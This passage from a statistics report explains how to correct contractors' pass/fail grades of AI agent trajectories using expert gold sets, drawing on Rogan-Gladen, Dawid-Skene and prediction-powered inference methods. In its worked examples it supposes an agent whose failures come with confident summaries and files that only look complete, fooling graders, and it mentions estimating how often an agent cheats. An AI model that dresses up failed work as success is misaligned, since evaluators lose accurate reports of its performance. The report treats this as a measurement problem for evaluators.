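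Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, handle noisy uncertainty scores by fitting a smooth curve from score to selection probability. On chest X-rays, their method beat uniform sampling at every budget they plotted and gave roughly the precision of nearly three times as many human labels. That figure doesn't carry over to a single pass rate, because they were estimating an odds ratio between two age groups.

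### When it beats uniform sampling

Active selection helps only when the grader's errors are concentrated in some trajectories and the evaluator can tell which ones. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) simulated different concentrations of errors and found that active selection had no advantage over a fixed selection rate when the cheap grader was equally likely to be wrong on every item. Pass or fail grades limit the possible gain, because an accurate grader makes few errors that could be concentrated in particular trajectories.

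On real data, they estimated how often people would prefer one chatbot's answers to another's, using a large AI model as the expensive grader and a small one as the cheap grader. Active selection reached a set precision with about 40% of the budget that the expensive grader alone would have needed. Most of that saving came from using the cheap grader at all. Active selection gained fairly little over the best uniform rate on this dataset and on a question-answering dataset with human labels. It gained more on a version of the chatbot data without the cases of middling difficulty.

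Liu and colleagues' comparison is even less favourable. Li and colleagues' method had a lower error than uniform sampling from the same starting labels for 18 of the 19 systems, but it had a lower error than plain proportional sampling within ten score strata for only four. It also exceeded its nominal budget in about 48% of runs, because it decides separately and at random whether to label each item, which fixes only the expected number of labels. All these results come from AI judges or other models, which usually supply a graded score. Contractors who give only a pass or fail reveal much less about where they may be wrong, so an evaluator who wants to try active selection should at least ask them for a confidence rating.

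Cost affects how many expert grades to buy as well as where to spend them. For a uniform selection rate $p$, Angelopoulos and colleagues derive

$$p = \sqrt{\frac{c_C}{c_E} \cdot \frac{m}{\mathrm{Var}(Y) - m}},$$

where $c_C$ and $c_E$ are the prices of a contractor grade and an expert grade, and $m$ is the mean squared gap between the expert verdict and the cheap prediction of it. (If $m$ is too large, the formula no longer applies and experts should grade everything.) In the running example $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ is 0.24. If the evaluator counts a contractor pass as 0.80 and a failure as 0.07, the rates at which experts pass them, $m$ is about 0.109.

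At this level of accuracy, if a contractor grade costs a tenth as much as an expert grade, experts should grade about 29% of the trajectories. The total cost is then only 18% lower than with experts alone, for the same precision. If a contractor grade costs a fiftieth as much, experts should grade 13% and the saving is 39%. Both figures assume that the evaluator can run the agent as often as needed at negligible cost.

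### Selecting in waves

An evaluator with no earlier gold set can use a first batch of expert grades to learn where contractors go wrong, then use what they learned to choose the second batch. Kluger and Bates (2026), in *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*, provide estimators and confidence intervals for this design. In each wave, the evaluator sets new selection probabilities based on the data so far, and trajectories skipped in one wave can still be selected in the next.

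Suppose the first wave selects each trajectory with probability 5%, and the second selects each remaining doubtful one with probability 20%. A trajectory picked in the first wave gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20 for that wave. A doubtful trajectory picked in the second wave gets a weight of 1/(0.95 × 0.20), or about 5.3, because there was a 95% chance that the first wave would not pick it. The evaluator multiplies each weight by a share fixed in advance for its wave, such as one half each. The guarantee holds for large samples and requires every probability in every wave to stay away from both 0 and 1.

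Pooling the two batches is riskier. If the first batch contains no contractor errors in some group, the rule assigns few further grades to that group, and the lucky result keeps too much influence on the estimate. When Liu and colleagues set quotas from a pilot and then averaged all the labels within each stratum, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. An unbiased way of combining the same labels raised this to only 85% to 93%, because small samples gave unstable standard errors. For a few hundred expert grades, quotas fixed in advance are usually better.

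Ham and colleagues decide after each grade whether to buy another. Their procedure tests whether a rate equals one stated value or another, and stops when the evidence is strong enough. In numerical experiments, it cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of human-only and AI-only grading. It is better suited to deciding whether a pass rate meets a threshold than to estimating the rate.

Some methods, such as *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), deliberately give up unbiasedness. *Metric Match* estimates how well an AI judge agrees with humans. It draws 20 random subsets and sends humans the one on which the judge's agreement with other AI models is closest to its value on the full dataset. The average error was 18.7% lower than with random selection. An evaluator could use a similar method to compare contractor pools quickly, but it lacks the guarantee that a certificate needs.

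### Keeping the contractors' verdicts hidden

A well-drawn sample is of little use if the experts copy the grades they are supposed to check. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares human assessors' labels with GPT-4o's in a public evaluation of systems that answer questions with citations. The assessors judged whether each cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence. They matched GPT-4o's label 56% of the time on the 22 topics they judged from scratch, and 72.1% of the time on 14 other topics where they saw its label first.

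The topics differed, so some of the 16-point rise may not come from seeing the label. Still, the disagreements suggest that people anchored on the label in close calls but overruled it when it looked badly wrong. Cases where GPT-4o's label was "partial" and the human's was "none" fell from 15.1% to 8.5%, while cases where GPT-4o's was "full" and the human's was "none" stayed at about 6%.

The assessors clearly made some mistakes. When another person re-judged a sample of the disagreements from scratch, that person sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessor. Showing experts the label might prevent some mistakes, but a second blind expert can catch them without making the standard depend on the grades under test. If experts who saw the contractors' verdicts adopted them in a third of the 26 disagreements, in equal proportion for passes and failures, the measured gap would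 shrink from 5 points to about 3.3, and the difference estimate would rise from 41% to 42.7%. The interval would also narrow, even though the estimate would be less accurate.

To blind the experts, the evaluator should remove the contractors' notes and highlights along with their grades, shuffle passes and failures together, and not tell the experts the quotas. An expert who receives a batch containing only contractor passes knows every contractor verdict in advance.

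### Several runs of the same task

If the 2,000 trajectories are ten runs of each of 200 tasks, the evaluator can draw individual runs or draw tasks first and then several runs of each. Drawing individual runs spreads the expert grades over more tasks. Drawing tasks first saves time, because an expert has to learn each task only once. For example, the evaluator could draw 40 tasks at random and then five runs at random from each. Every trajectory would have a 20% × 50% = 10% chance of selection, as in the simple design, but the 200 grades couldn't be treated as 200 independent draws.

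Contractors who misread one task's rubric will probably make the same mistake on most of its runs, and an expert who has settled on a reading of the task will apply it to all five. The analysis should therefore treat the task as the unit. The evaluator averages the gap between expert and contractor within each task, and calculates the standard error of the correction from the spread of those 40 averages:

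$$SE = \frac{s_g}{\sqrt{40}},$$

where $s_g$ is the standard deviation of the task averages. How much precision this costs depends on how alike the runs of a task are.

A claim about new tasks needs an analysis that groups runs by task, even if the evaluator samples runs individually. Cross-fitting needs the same grouping, with all runs of a task in the same half of the gold set. Otherwise, the fitted correction will look better than it would on a new task.

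## Can error rates measured on one agent be reused for another?

Error rates measured on one agent usually can't be reused for another if the evaluator wants to publish the new agent's pass rate or compare agents that perform about equally well. Reuse would save expert grading. The corrections described so far need expert grades on each agent's own trajectories, so ten agents with 200 grades each would require 2,000. An older correction from medical screening needs only the contractors' sensitivity and specificity. If those were the same for every agent, one set of 200 expert grades would be enough.

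### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Contractors pass a trajectory either because it succeeded and they recognised the success, or because it failed and they missed the failure. If $\theta$ is the true pass rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, contractors will pass a share

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = (1-q_0) + \theta\,(q_1+q_0-1).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

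$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1} = \frac{0.46+0.85-1}{0.75} \approx 41.3\%.$$

The numerator subtracts the 15% of trajectories that contractors would pass even if the agent always failed. The denominator is Youden's J, and dividing by it undoes the shrinkage that contractor mistakes cause.

Dividing by J also magnifies random error. If the contractors' pass rate is one point too high by chance, the corrected rate is $1/J$ points too high, so the variance grows as $1/J^2$. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance as

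$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\,q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\,q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right],$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of gold trajectories that experts passed and failed. The formula assumes that the gold set is separate from the $N$ trajectories being corrected, as it would be if the evaluator reused it for a new agent. With the figures from the running example, the 95% margin is 6.8 points. If sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, J would be 0.2 and the margin about 36 points. If J were zero, contractors would pass the same share of trajectories however good the agent was, and no formula could recover the true rate from their grades.

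When the true rate is low, the corrected estimate depends almost entirely on specificity. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in which 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The standard error is so large mainly because specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. An estimate of how often an agent cheats would be similarly imprecise if the gold set contained few honest trajectories, although a random gold set would normally contain many.

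### Why one gold set might serve many agents

Lee and colleagues studied AI judges, but their argument applies to any grader. Suppose a grader's chance of making a mistake depends only on whether the trajectory truly succeeded. A better agent will succeed more often, but contractors will still recognise 90% of the successes and catch 85% of the failures. The Rogan-Gladen correction therefore remains valid when the pass rate changes.

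Corrections based on the average gap between experts and contractors don't have this property. Nor does Tenenbein's method, which uses the shares of contractor passes and failures that experts would pass. With error rates held constant and sampling error ignored, the old gold set would give these estimates:

| True pass rate | Contractors report | Rogan-Gladen | Subtract the old 5-point gap | Tenenbein's method |
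| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 30% | 20% | 25% | 29% |
| 40% | 45% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 75% | 80% | 70% | 62% |

All three corrections work for an agent with a 40% pass rate because that was the rate in the gold set. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with a true rate of 50% and gold-set rates from 25% to 75%, where only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased.

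Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that if the gold set comes from another agent, the weighted estimator described earlier gives the right answer on average only when its weight is $1/J$. With that weight, it is the Rogan-Gladen correction.

### An agent whose failures look more convincing

Lee and colleagues built constant error rates into their simulations. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail if, for example, response length or style affects the judge differently in the two datasets.

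Suppose a new agent has a true pass rate of 60%. When it fails, it writes a confident summary and leaves behind files that look complete. Contractors still recognise 90% of its successes but catch only 70% of its failures, so they pass

$$0.60 \times 0.90 + 0.40 \times 0.30 = 66\%.$$

The old correction turns this into $(0.66 + 0.85 - 1)/0.75 = 68\%$, which is 8 points too high, while the contractors' uncorrected figure was only 6 points too high. Subtracting the old 5-point gap happens to give 61%, but the table above shows how badly that method can do for other agents. The usual interval around the 68% runs from 61% to 75% and just misses the true value of 60%. A larger old gold set would narrow the interval but not move it closer to the true value.

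Fiedler derives a general expression for this error. If sensitivity differs from its old value by $\Delta q_1$ and specificity by $\Delta q_0$, the reused correction is off by

$$\frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J_{\text{old}}} = \frac{0 + 0.40 \times 0.15}{0.75} = 0.08.$$

With the old J of 0.75, even a 5-point fall in specificity makes the estimate 4 points too high for an agent with a 40% pass rate.

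The correction comes from medicine, where researchers have long known that error rates vary between groups of patients. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, write that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rarer. A likely reason, given in the background to *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a study of stomach infections, is that specificity depends on which other conditions the uninfected patients have, and sensitivity on how severe the disease is. By analogy, a weak agent may fail in obvious ways and a strong agent only in ways that are hard to spot. Contractors' specificity would then fall as agents improve, as in the example.

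There is direct evidence of such variation for AI judges. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which an answer's length, or the family of the model that wrote it, influenced the verdict. Chen and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o-mini's specificity was 74% when it compared Claude Opus 4's answers with Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but 44% when it compared them with Qwen3's. Each figure is based on only about 25 human votes, so part of the difference may be chance. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for contractors grading different agents. Length and polish could plausibly sway contractors too, although they have no model family to favour.

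### A comparison that came out backwards

Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models to test how much such variation matters. The true gap between the models was 5 points, and the judge's J was 0.30 for the first model. The shared correction became more biased as J for the second model rose. When that J reached 0.60, the correction was more biased than the judge's raw grades, and its intervals contained the truth less often. In a separate set of simulations, a difference in J of only 0.05 made the intervals unreliable even for moderately good judges. PPI++, the weighted correction, used separate gold labels for each model and stayed close to its nominal coverage throughout.

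The case study used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Two AI judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read solutions written by two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. With the final answers hidden, the judges decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true verdicts. For the shared correction, Fiedler measured each judge's error rates on Qwen 2.5 and applied them to both models, as an evaluator might do with a new model.

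| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Difference in J (95% interval) | True gap | Uncorrected | Shared Rogan-Gladen | PPI++, separate labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to +0.02) | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
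| Maths, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to +0.08) | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

(The last four columns give Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points.)

In biology, Gemma 3 was the more accurate model, but the shared correction put it 22 to 33 points behind, with both intervals entirely below zero. The main cause was a difference in sensitivity, as Mistral Large rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct solutions but only 1% of Qwen 2.5's. The shared correction counted the extra rejections as wrong answers by Gemma 3, and dividing by a small J magnified the mistake.

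PPI++ got the direction right but made the gap too large. Fiedler also ran it with twice as many labels, and three of the four biology intervals missed the true value. All four intervals came from the same random split of the questions, so the three misses are closer to one failure than to three separate ones. Separate labels therefore don't guarantee a good answer when the judge is this poor.

In the table, PPI++ and the shared correction used the same total number of labels, but PPI++ divided them between the two models. Sharing therefore saved no labels in this comparison. It would save labels only if the evaluator reused the gold set for more models.

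### Checks before reuse, and what they miss

Fiedler proposes two checks before anyone trusts a shared correction. J should be large enough for a stable estimate, and the difference in J between the two models should be small relative to its uncertainty. In biology, both checks clearly indicated a problem.

In maths, both intervals for the difference in J contained zero, but the shared correction still gave Qwen 2.5 a clear win in what was nearly a tie. Fiedler therefore describes an interval containing zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction. An equivalence test would be a stricter check.

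Comparing J also misses some differences completely. If contractors are slightly more lenient with the new agent, sensitivity might rise from 90% to 95% while specificity falls from 85% to 80%. J stays at 0.75, but the reused correction gives an estimate 6.7 points too high. A comparison of J is worst at detecting changes like the medical pattern described above, where sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions.

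Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is therefore better. This would have detected the problem with Mistral Large in maths, since its sensitivity was 6 points lower on Gemma 3, with an interval from 2 to 10 points. With Gemma 4 as the judge, sensitivity was about 4 points lower, but the interval just included zero, so the check would have missed a difference that alone shifts the comparison by about 4.5 points, by the formula above.

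The larger difficulty is that these checks need many expert grades. For the agent with convincing failures, J is 0.60 instead of 0.75. With 50 fresh expert grades, the interval for the difference would typically run from about −0.40 to +0.10, so the evaluator would probably see no problem. Even with 200, the interval would exclude zero only about half the time. An evaluator with those 200 grades can use them as a gold set for the new agent and no longer needs the old correction.

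Small audits can still catch large failures. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fitted a correction to an AI judge's scores on one system, then checked it on others using a small number of trusted labels from each. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, not from people. The correction worked on three ordinary variants of the system but failed on a deliberately unhelpful one, whose corrected scores were 0.31 too high on average. When a correction fails the check, they either refit it or decline to report an absolute score. This rule is sensible, but passing the check mainly rules out errors as large as 0.31.

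Checking whether the corrected pass rate is possible requires no new expert grades. If contractors passed only 10% of a new agent's trajectories, the old correction would give $(0.10 - 0.15)/0.75$, or about −7%. Edwards and colleagues note that such impossible results can mean that the error rates don't carry over to the new group. In this example, contractors must have caught about 90% of the failures or more, so their specificity can't still be 85%, unless sampling error explains the gap. The check catches only extreme cases, and the 68% in the earlier example would have passed.

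### Which correction to use with a fresh gold set

Once experts have graded a random sample of the agent's own trajectories, the Rogan-Gladen correction is valid but less precise than the difference and regression estimators. In the running example, its margin for future runs is about 6.3 points, compared with 5.2 for the difference estimator, 4.8 for the regression estimator, and 6.8 for the expert grades alone.

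The weights explain this order. The best weight is 0.73 in the example, and it can't exceed 1 because it is a difference between two pass rates. The difference estimator uses a weight of 1, and the Rogan-Gladen correction uses $1/J$, which is 1.33 here and at least 1 for any grader who does better than chance. Variance increases as the weight moves away from the best value, so the Rogan-Gladen correction comes last unless the grader is perfect.

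Chen and colleagues prove the same ordering for large samples. In their simulations of 2,000 items, with sensitivity and specificity both at 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from the weighted correction. On their real chatbot comparisons, 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with the weighted correction and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but they were too wide to be of much use.

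Lee and colleagues also compared their corrected estimate with a simple average of the same number of human labels. None of the seven AI judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to outperform the average, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. Under their condition, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must have a J above about 0.71, even if it can provide unlimited grades.

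The two papers recommend different estimators because they consider different situations. Chen and colleagues assume that the gold set is a random sample of the data being corrected, and leave changes between datasets to future work. Lee and colleagues allow the pass rate to change but assume that the error rates stay the same. An evaluator who has fresh expert grades should use the estimator Chen and colleagues recommend. If there are no fresh grades, the only option is the Rogan-Gladen correction, and the evaluator has to defend the assumption that the error rates have not changed.

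### Using old error rates as bounds

An evaluator could also combine a fresh gold set with partial knowledge of the contractors' error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood to do this for AI judges. The method finds the pass rate, sensitivity and specificity that together make the observed grades most probable, while keeping the two error rates within set bounds.

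By their formula, knowing sensitivity and specificity exactly would cut the margin in the running example from 4.8 points to 2.8. But if the values are wrong, the estimate has a bias that more data won't remove. For example, the new agent has a 60% pass rate. If experts have graded 200 of its 2,000 trajectories and the evaluator fixes specificity at the old 85%, the method estimates about 67% on average, because the 1,800 trajectories with only contractor grades outweigh the expert ones.

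Shen and colleagues reduce this problem by taking the bounds from the same agent's gold set. They use 75% credible intervals, ranges with a 75% probability of containing the error rate given the data and a flat prior. On real datasets, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, about as much as 10% more expert grades would. Grouping the data by the judge's confidence and setting separate bounds for each group raised the largest reduction to about 30%.

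Those are gains in average accuracy, but a certificate also needs an interval with known coverage. The paper's theory covers only error rates fixed at single values, not bounds estimated from the gold set. Until someone extends the theory to estimated bounds, the regression estimator is the safer choice for the published figure. The paper lists transferring error rates from one task to another as future work.

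### When each agent needs its own gold set

An agent needs its own gold set if the evaluator will publish the agent's pass rate as a measurement, or if the decision depends on a difference between agents of about ten points or less. New expert grades are even more important if the new agent uses a different underlying model, writes longer or more polished reports, or is much more capable than the old one. They are also more important if the tasks or rubric change, because sensitivity and specificity describe how contractors graded particular kinds of success and failure.

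Fresh expert grades increase the stated uncertainty. Suppose the evaluator compares the agent from the running example with the new one, whose true pass rate is 20 points higher. Reusing the old gold set of 200 gives an estimated gap of about 27 points with a margin of 5, so the interval excludes the true gap. If experts instead grade 100 trajectories from each agent, the estimate is right on average, with a margin of about 10.

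Reuse is reasonable for rough screening, such as choosing which of twenty versions of the same agent to study properly. Even then, the evaluator should try a range of error rates, as Edwards and colleagues suggest for studies that have no validation data. If contractors pass 66% of a new agent's trajectories, a sensitivity between 85% and 95% and a specificity between 70% and 90% imply a true pass rate between 55% and 75%, before allowing for sampling error. That range supports a claim that the agent succeeds more than half the time, but not that it beats a rival that succeeds 60% of the time.

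## Can contractor accuracy be estimated with few or no expert grades?

Giving every agent its own gold set is expensive, but contractors' error rates can be estimated from their verdicts alone if several contractors grade the same trajectories and make mistakes independently. They then agree more often than chance only because they are all responding to what the agent did, so the amount of agreement shows how accurate they are. If they also share mistakes, the same calculation overestimates their accuracy, and the problem may not be detectable from the verdicts.

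### The Dawid-Skene model

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the standard method, originally for errors in patient records. It is a latent-class model that treats the true verdict on each item as unobserved and gives each grader a separate table of error rates. With pass or fail verdicts, each table has two unknowns, the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The model also assumes conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether a trajectory succeeded, learning that one contractor misgraded it doesn't change the probability that another did.

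The method starts with a guess at the true verdicts, usually the majority vote. It counts each contractor's errors against that guess, uses the resulting error rates to work out which verdicts are probably true, and then repeats both steps with the updated verdicts.

Suppose the current estimate of the pass rate is 40%, and three contractors have graded one trajectory:

| Contractor | Verdict | Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance of this verdict on a success | Chance on a failure |
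| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Pass | 90% | 85% | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| B | Pass | 80% | 70% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| C | Fail | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.90 |

In the first step, the evaluator multiplies the chances together, along with the pass rate or the failure rate:

$$\text{success: } 0.40 \times 0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.05 = 0.0144, \qquad \text{failure: } 0.60 \times 0.15 \times 0.30 \times 0.90 = 0.0243.$$

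The probability that the trajectory succeeded is 0.0144/(0.0144 + 0.0243), or 37%. A majority vote would have passed it, but failure is more likely under the model because C rarely fails a good trajectory and B passes 30% of bad ones.

In the second step, the trajectory counts as 0.37 of a success and 0.63 of a failure. A passed it, so A's record gains 0.37 of a correct pass and 0.63 of a wrongful pass. C failed it, so C's record gains 0.63 of a correct fail and 0.37 of a wrongful fail. The evaluator does this for every trajectory and recalculates the rates. If the success probabilities of 1,000 trajectories add up to 410, and the trajectories A passed contribute 365 of that, A's new sensitivity is 365/410, or 89%, and the new pass rate is 410/1,000, or 41%.

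The evaluator then repeats both steps with the new rates until the rates stop changing. This is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call a "slow but sure" way to find the error rates that make the observed verdicts most probable. EM can stop at a local maximum instead of the best overall solution, so it is worth running from several starting points.

### When do the verdicts determine the answer?

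Two contractors can produce four combinations of pass/fail verdicts on a trajectory. The shares of the four combinations add up to 100%, so only three are free to vary. But there are five unknowns, the true pass rate and each contractor's two error rates, so many different sets of values fit the data equally well.

| Design | Free proportions | Unknowns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One contractor, one agent | 1 | 3 |
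| Two contractors, one agent | 3 | 5 |
| Three contractors, one agent | 7 | 7 |
| Two contractors, two agents with different pass rates | 6 | 6 |

The running example belongs in the first row because each trajectory has one contractor grade. The evaluator would need two more contractors to grade the same trajectories, or at least a good sample of them.

It is easiest to see why three contractors are enough by looking at pairs. The covariance of two contractors' verdicts is the share of trajectories they both pass minus the share they would both pass by chance. If their mistakes are conditionally independent, it equals

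$$\mathrm{Cov}(C_1, C_2) = \theta(1-\theta)\,J_1 J_2,$$

where $\theta$ is the true pass rate and $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the contractors' values of Youden's J. Three contractors form three pairs. Multiplying the covariances of the two pairs that include the first contractor, and dividing by the covariance of the remaining pair, leaves $\theta(1-\theta)J_1^2$. The shares that each contractor passes, and the share that all three pass, supply the remaining equations.

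Equal counts are necessary but don't guarantee an answer. If one contractor guesses, that contractor's J is zero, so two of the three covariances are also zero and the calculation fails.

Even with good contractors, the model always has two solutions, because it is impossible to tell from the verdicts alone which hidden group is the successes. A 40% pass rate with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity produces the same verdicts as a 60% pass rate with 15% sensitivity and 10% specificity. Statisticians call this label swapping and resolve it by assuming that graders do better than chance, so that J is positive.

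That assumption is usually safe for a whole pool of contractors but not for every member. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes one contractor who had rated AI outputs for several companies and admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. One such person among many does little harm, because the model can give each contractor a separate J, which can be negative. The assumption fails when most of the pool misunderstands a task in the same way.

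The last row of the table is the design from Hui and Walter's *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (1980). They showed that two medical tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different disease prevalence. Each population contributes three free proportions but adds only one unknown, its own prevalence. In agent evaluation, the populations would be trajectories from two agents with different pass rates.

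The count works only if each contractor has the same error rates for both agents. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005), a veterinary paper on this design, lists this as one of its assumptions. The previous section gave reasons to doubt it, and the design adds to that doubt because the further apart two agents are in ability, the more likely they are to fail in different ways.

Hui-Walter estimates can be far off when the method's assumptions fail. Suppose two contractors, each with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, grade an agent whose true pass rate is 40%. They also grade the agent with convincing failures, which has a true pass rate of 60% and lowers their specificity to 70%. Their mistakes are otherwise independent. The Hui-Walter equations have a plausible solution that puts the two pass rates at 51% and 80%. The contractors' raw pass rates, 45% and 66%, are both closer to the truth.

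### What shared mistakes do

Conditional independence is the harder assumption to defend. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts, of which 400 succeed and 600 fail. In 60 of the failures, the agent's final report convinces every contractor that the attempt succeeded. The contractors' mistakes on the other 940 attempts are independent. Each of the three contractors recognises 90% of the successes and catches 510 of the 600 failures, so sensitivity is again 90% and specificity 85%.

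With so many trajectories that sampling error is negligible, the Dawid-Skene model gives these results:

| | Truth | Dawid-Skene estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass rate | 40% | 46% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 92% |
| Specificity | 85% | 94% |
| Youden's J | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Each contractor alone would have reported 45%, so the model's estimate of the pass rate is slightly worse than any one contractor's. It is worse because the contractors share 60 mistakes. By the covariance formula, the covariance between two of these contractors would be 0.135 if their mistakes were independent. The shared mistakes raise it to 0.183, and the model can fit the extra agreement only by raising its estimates of the contractors' accuracy.

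All three contractors pass about 352 of the trajectories. The model gives each of those more than a 99.9% chance of being a success, but 60 of them, about one in six, are failures.

The verdicts would not reveal the error. With three contractors, there are as many unknowns as free proportions, and the wrong solution exactly reproduces the proportions of all eight verdict combinations. A fourth contractor makes a check possible in principle. But if the report misled that contractor too, the wrong solution would still predict the number of trajectories with zero, one, two, three or four passes to within about three in 1,000.

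### Why contractors might share mistakes

Contractors normally work from the same rubric and training, so an ambiguous rule can lead them all to the same wrong verdict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge tended to make mistakes on the same items. Its possible explanations include literal readings of the rubric, unwritten conventions, and shared training, but its data could not separate them. The first two could also affect contractors. *JABER* (2026), a study of quality control in annotation, adds response length and presentation order to these possible causes, and both could also sway people who use the same grading interface.

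Contractors may also consult the same AI model. The most recent evidence is Cox's September 2026 report on people who rate and correct ChatGPT's output for OpenAI's suppliers. Several had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said that colleagues do it "all the time". Mercor, one of the suppliers, told Cox that its contracts forbid this and that it removes anyone it catches. These accounts come from a few anonymous workers, so they show that some contractors use AI but not how often.

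In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) measured AI use among survey takers in July and August 2025. They flagged people who repeatedly copied and pasted text or who admitted using AI. On the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of participants on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) report that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing said they had seen AI use in their data.

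Both studies concern written answers. A contractor who asks a chatbot for a verdict and clicks "pass" pastes nothing into the form, so Xu and Malkin's main signal would not catch this. No comparable figure seems to exist for contractors who grade agent trajectories. The tenfold gap between the two platforms suggests the figure would depend heavily on whom the evaluator hires.

There is better evidence that people agree more when they see the same AI suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled the themes in quotations from community discussions, with five people per quotation. When they worked unaided, all five chose 8% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested, compared with 38% when the interface highlighted its suggestions in advance. The results also changed, and in one condition where workers saw suggestions, the number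 of quotations labelled with one theme rose from 4 of 200 to 19. Theme labelling is more subjective than deciding whether a program works, so the effect on pass or fail grades may be smaller.

Consulting different AI models would help less than it seems, because they share mistakes too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that its nine AI judges were all wrong on the same 5.1% of about 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect this on less than one item. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

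*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) reports the data for a similar check on 1,000 texts that experts had labelled toxic or harmless. GPT-4 missed about 20% of the toxic texts, GPT-4 Turbo 34% and Claude-2 66%. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have missed the same 4.5% of the toxic texts, but they all missed the same 14.2%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) attributes this kind of dependence to shared training data and model families. These causes apply to contractors only if they are passing on a model's verdicts.

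### Models that allow for shared mistakes

One remedy is to add dependence terms, which let chosen pairs of graders agree for reasons other than the truth. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) does this for AI judges. In one of its examples, two of three judges have similar training and prompts. A method that assumes independence counts their agreement as two separate pieces of evidence and picks the wrong label, even when it is given each judge's true error rates.

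The extra terms require more data. With three contractors, adding one term for each of the three pairs raises the number of unknowns from seven to ten, but the data provide only seven free proportions. With four contractors, there are 15 unknowns and 15 free proportions, which leaves none to test the model.

Another remedy is to give each trajectory its own difficulty, since people's errors do cluster on hard items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers labeled political science texts and disagreed more on the ambiguous ones. The usual difficulty model suits ambiguous transcripts, but it treats contractors as doing no worse than guessing, even on a very hard trajectory. It therefore can't account for the 60 convincing failures, which every contractor confidently gets wrong.

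Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, developed a third remedy, for AI judges that grade the same item several times. They had seven models judge 250 answers to reasoning questions, ten times each under three different prompts. The repeat verdicts were strongly correlated. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same item, $N$ verdicts are worth

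$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

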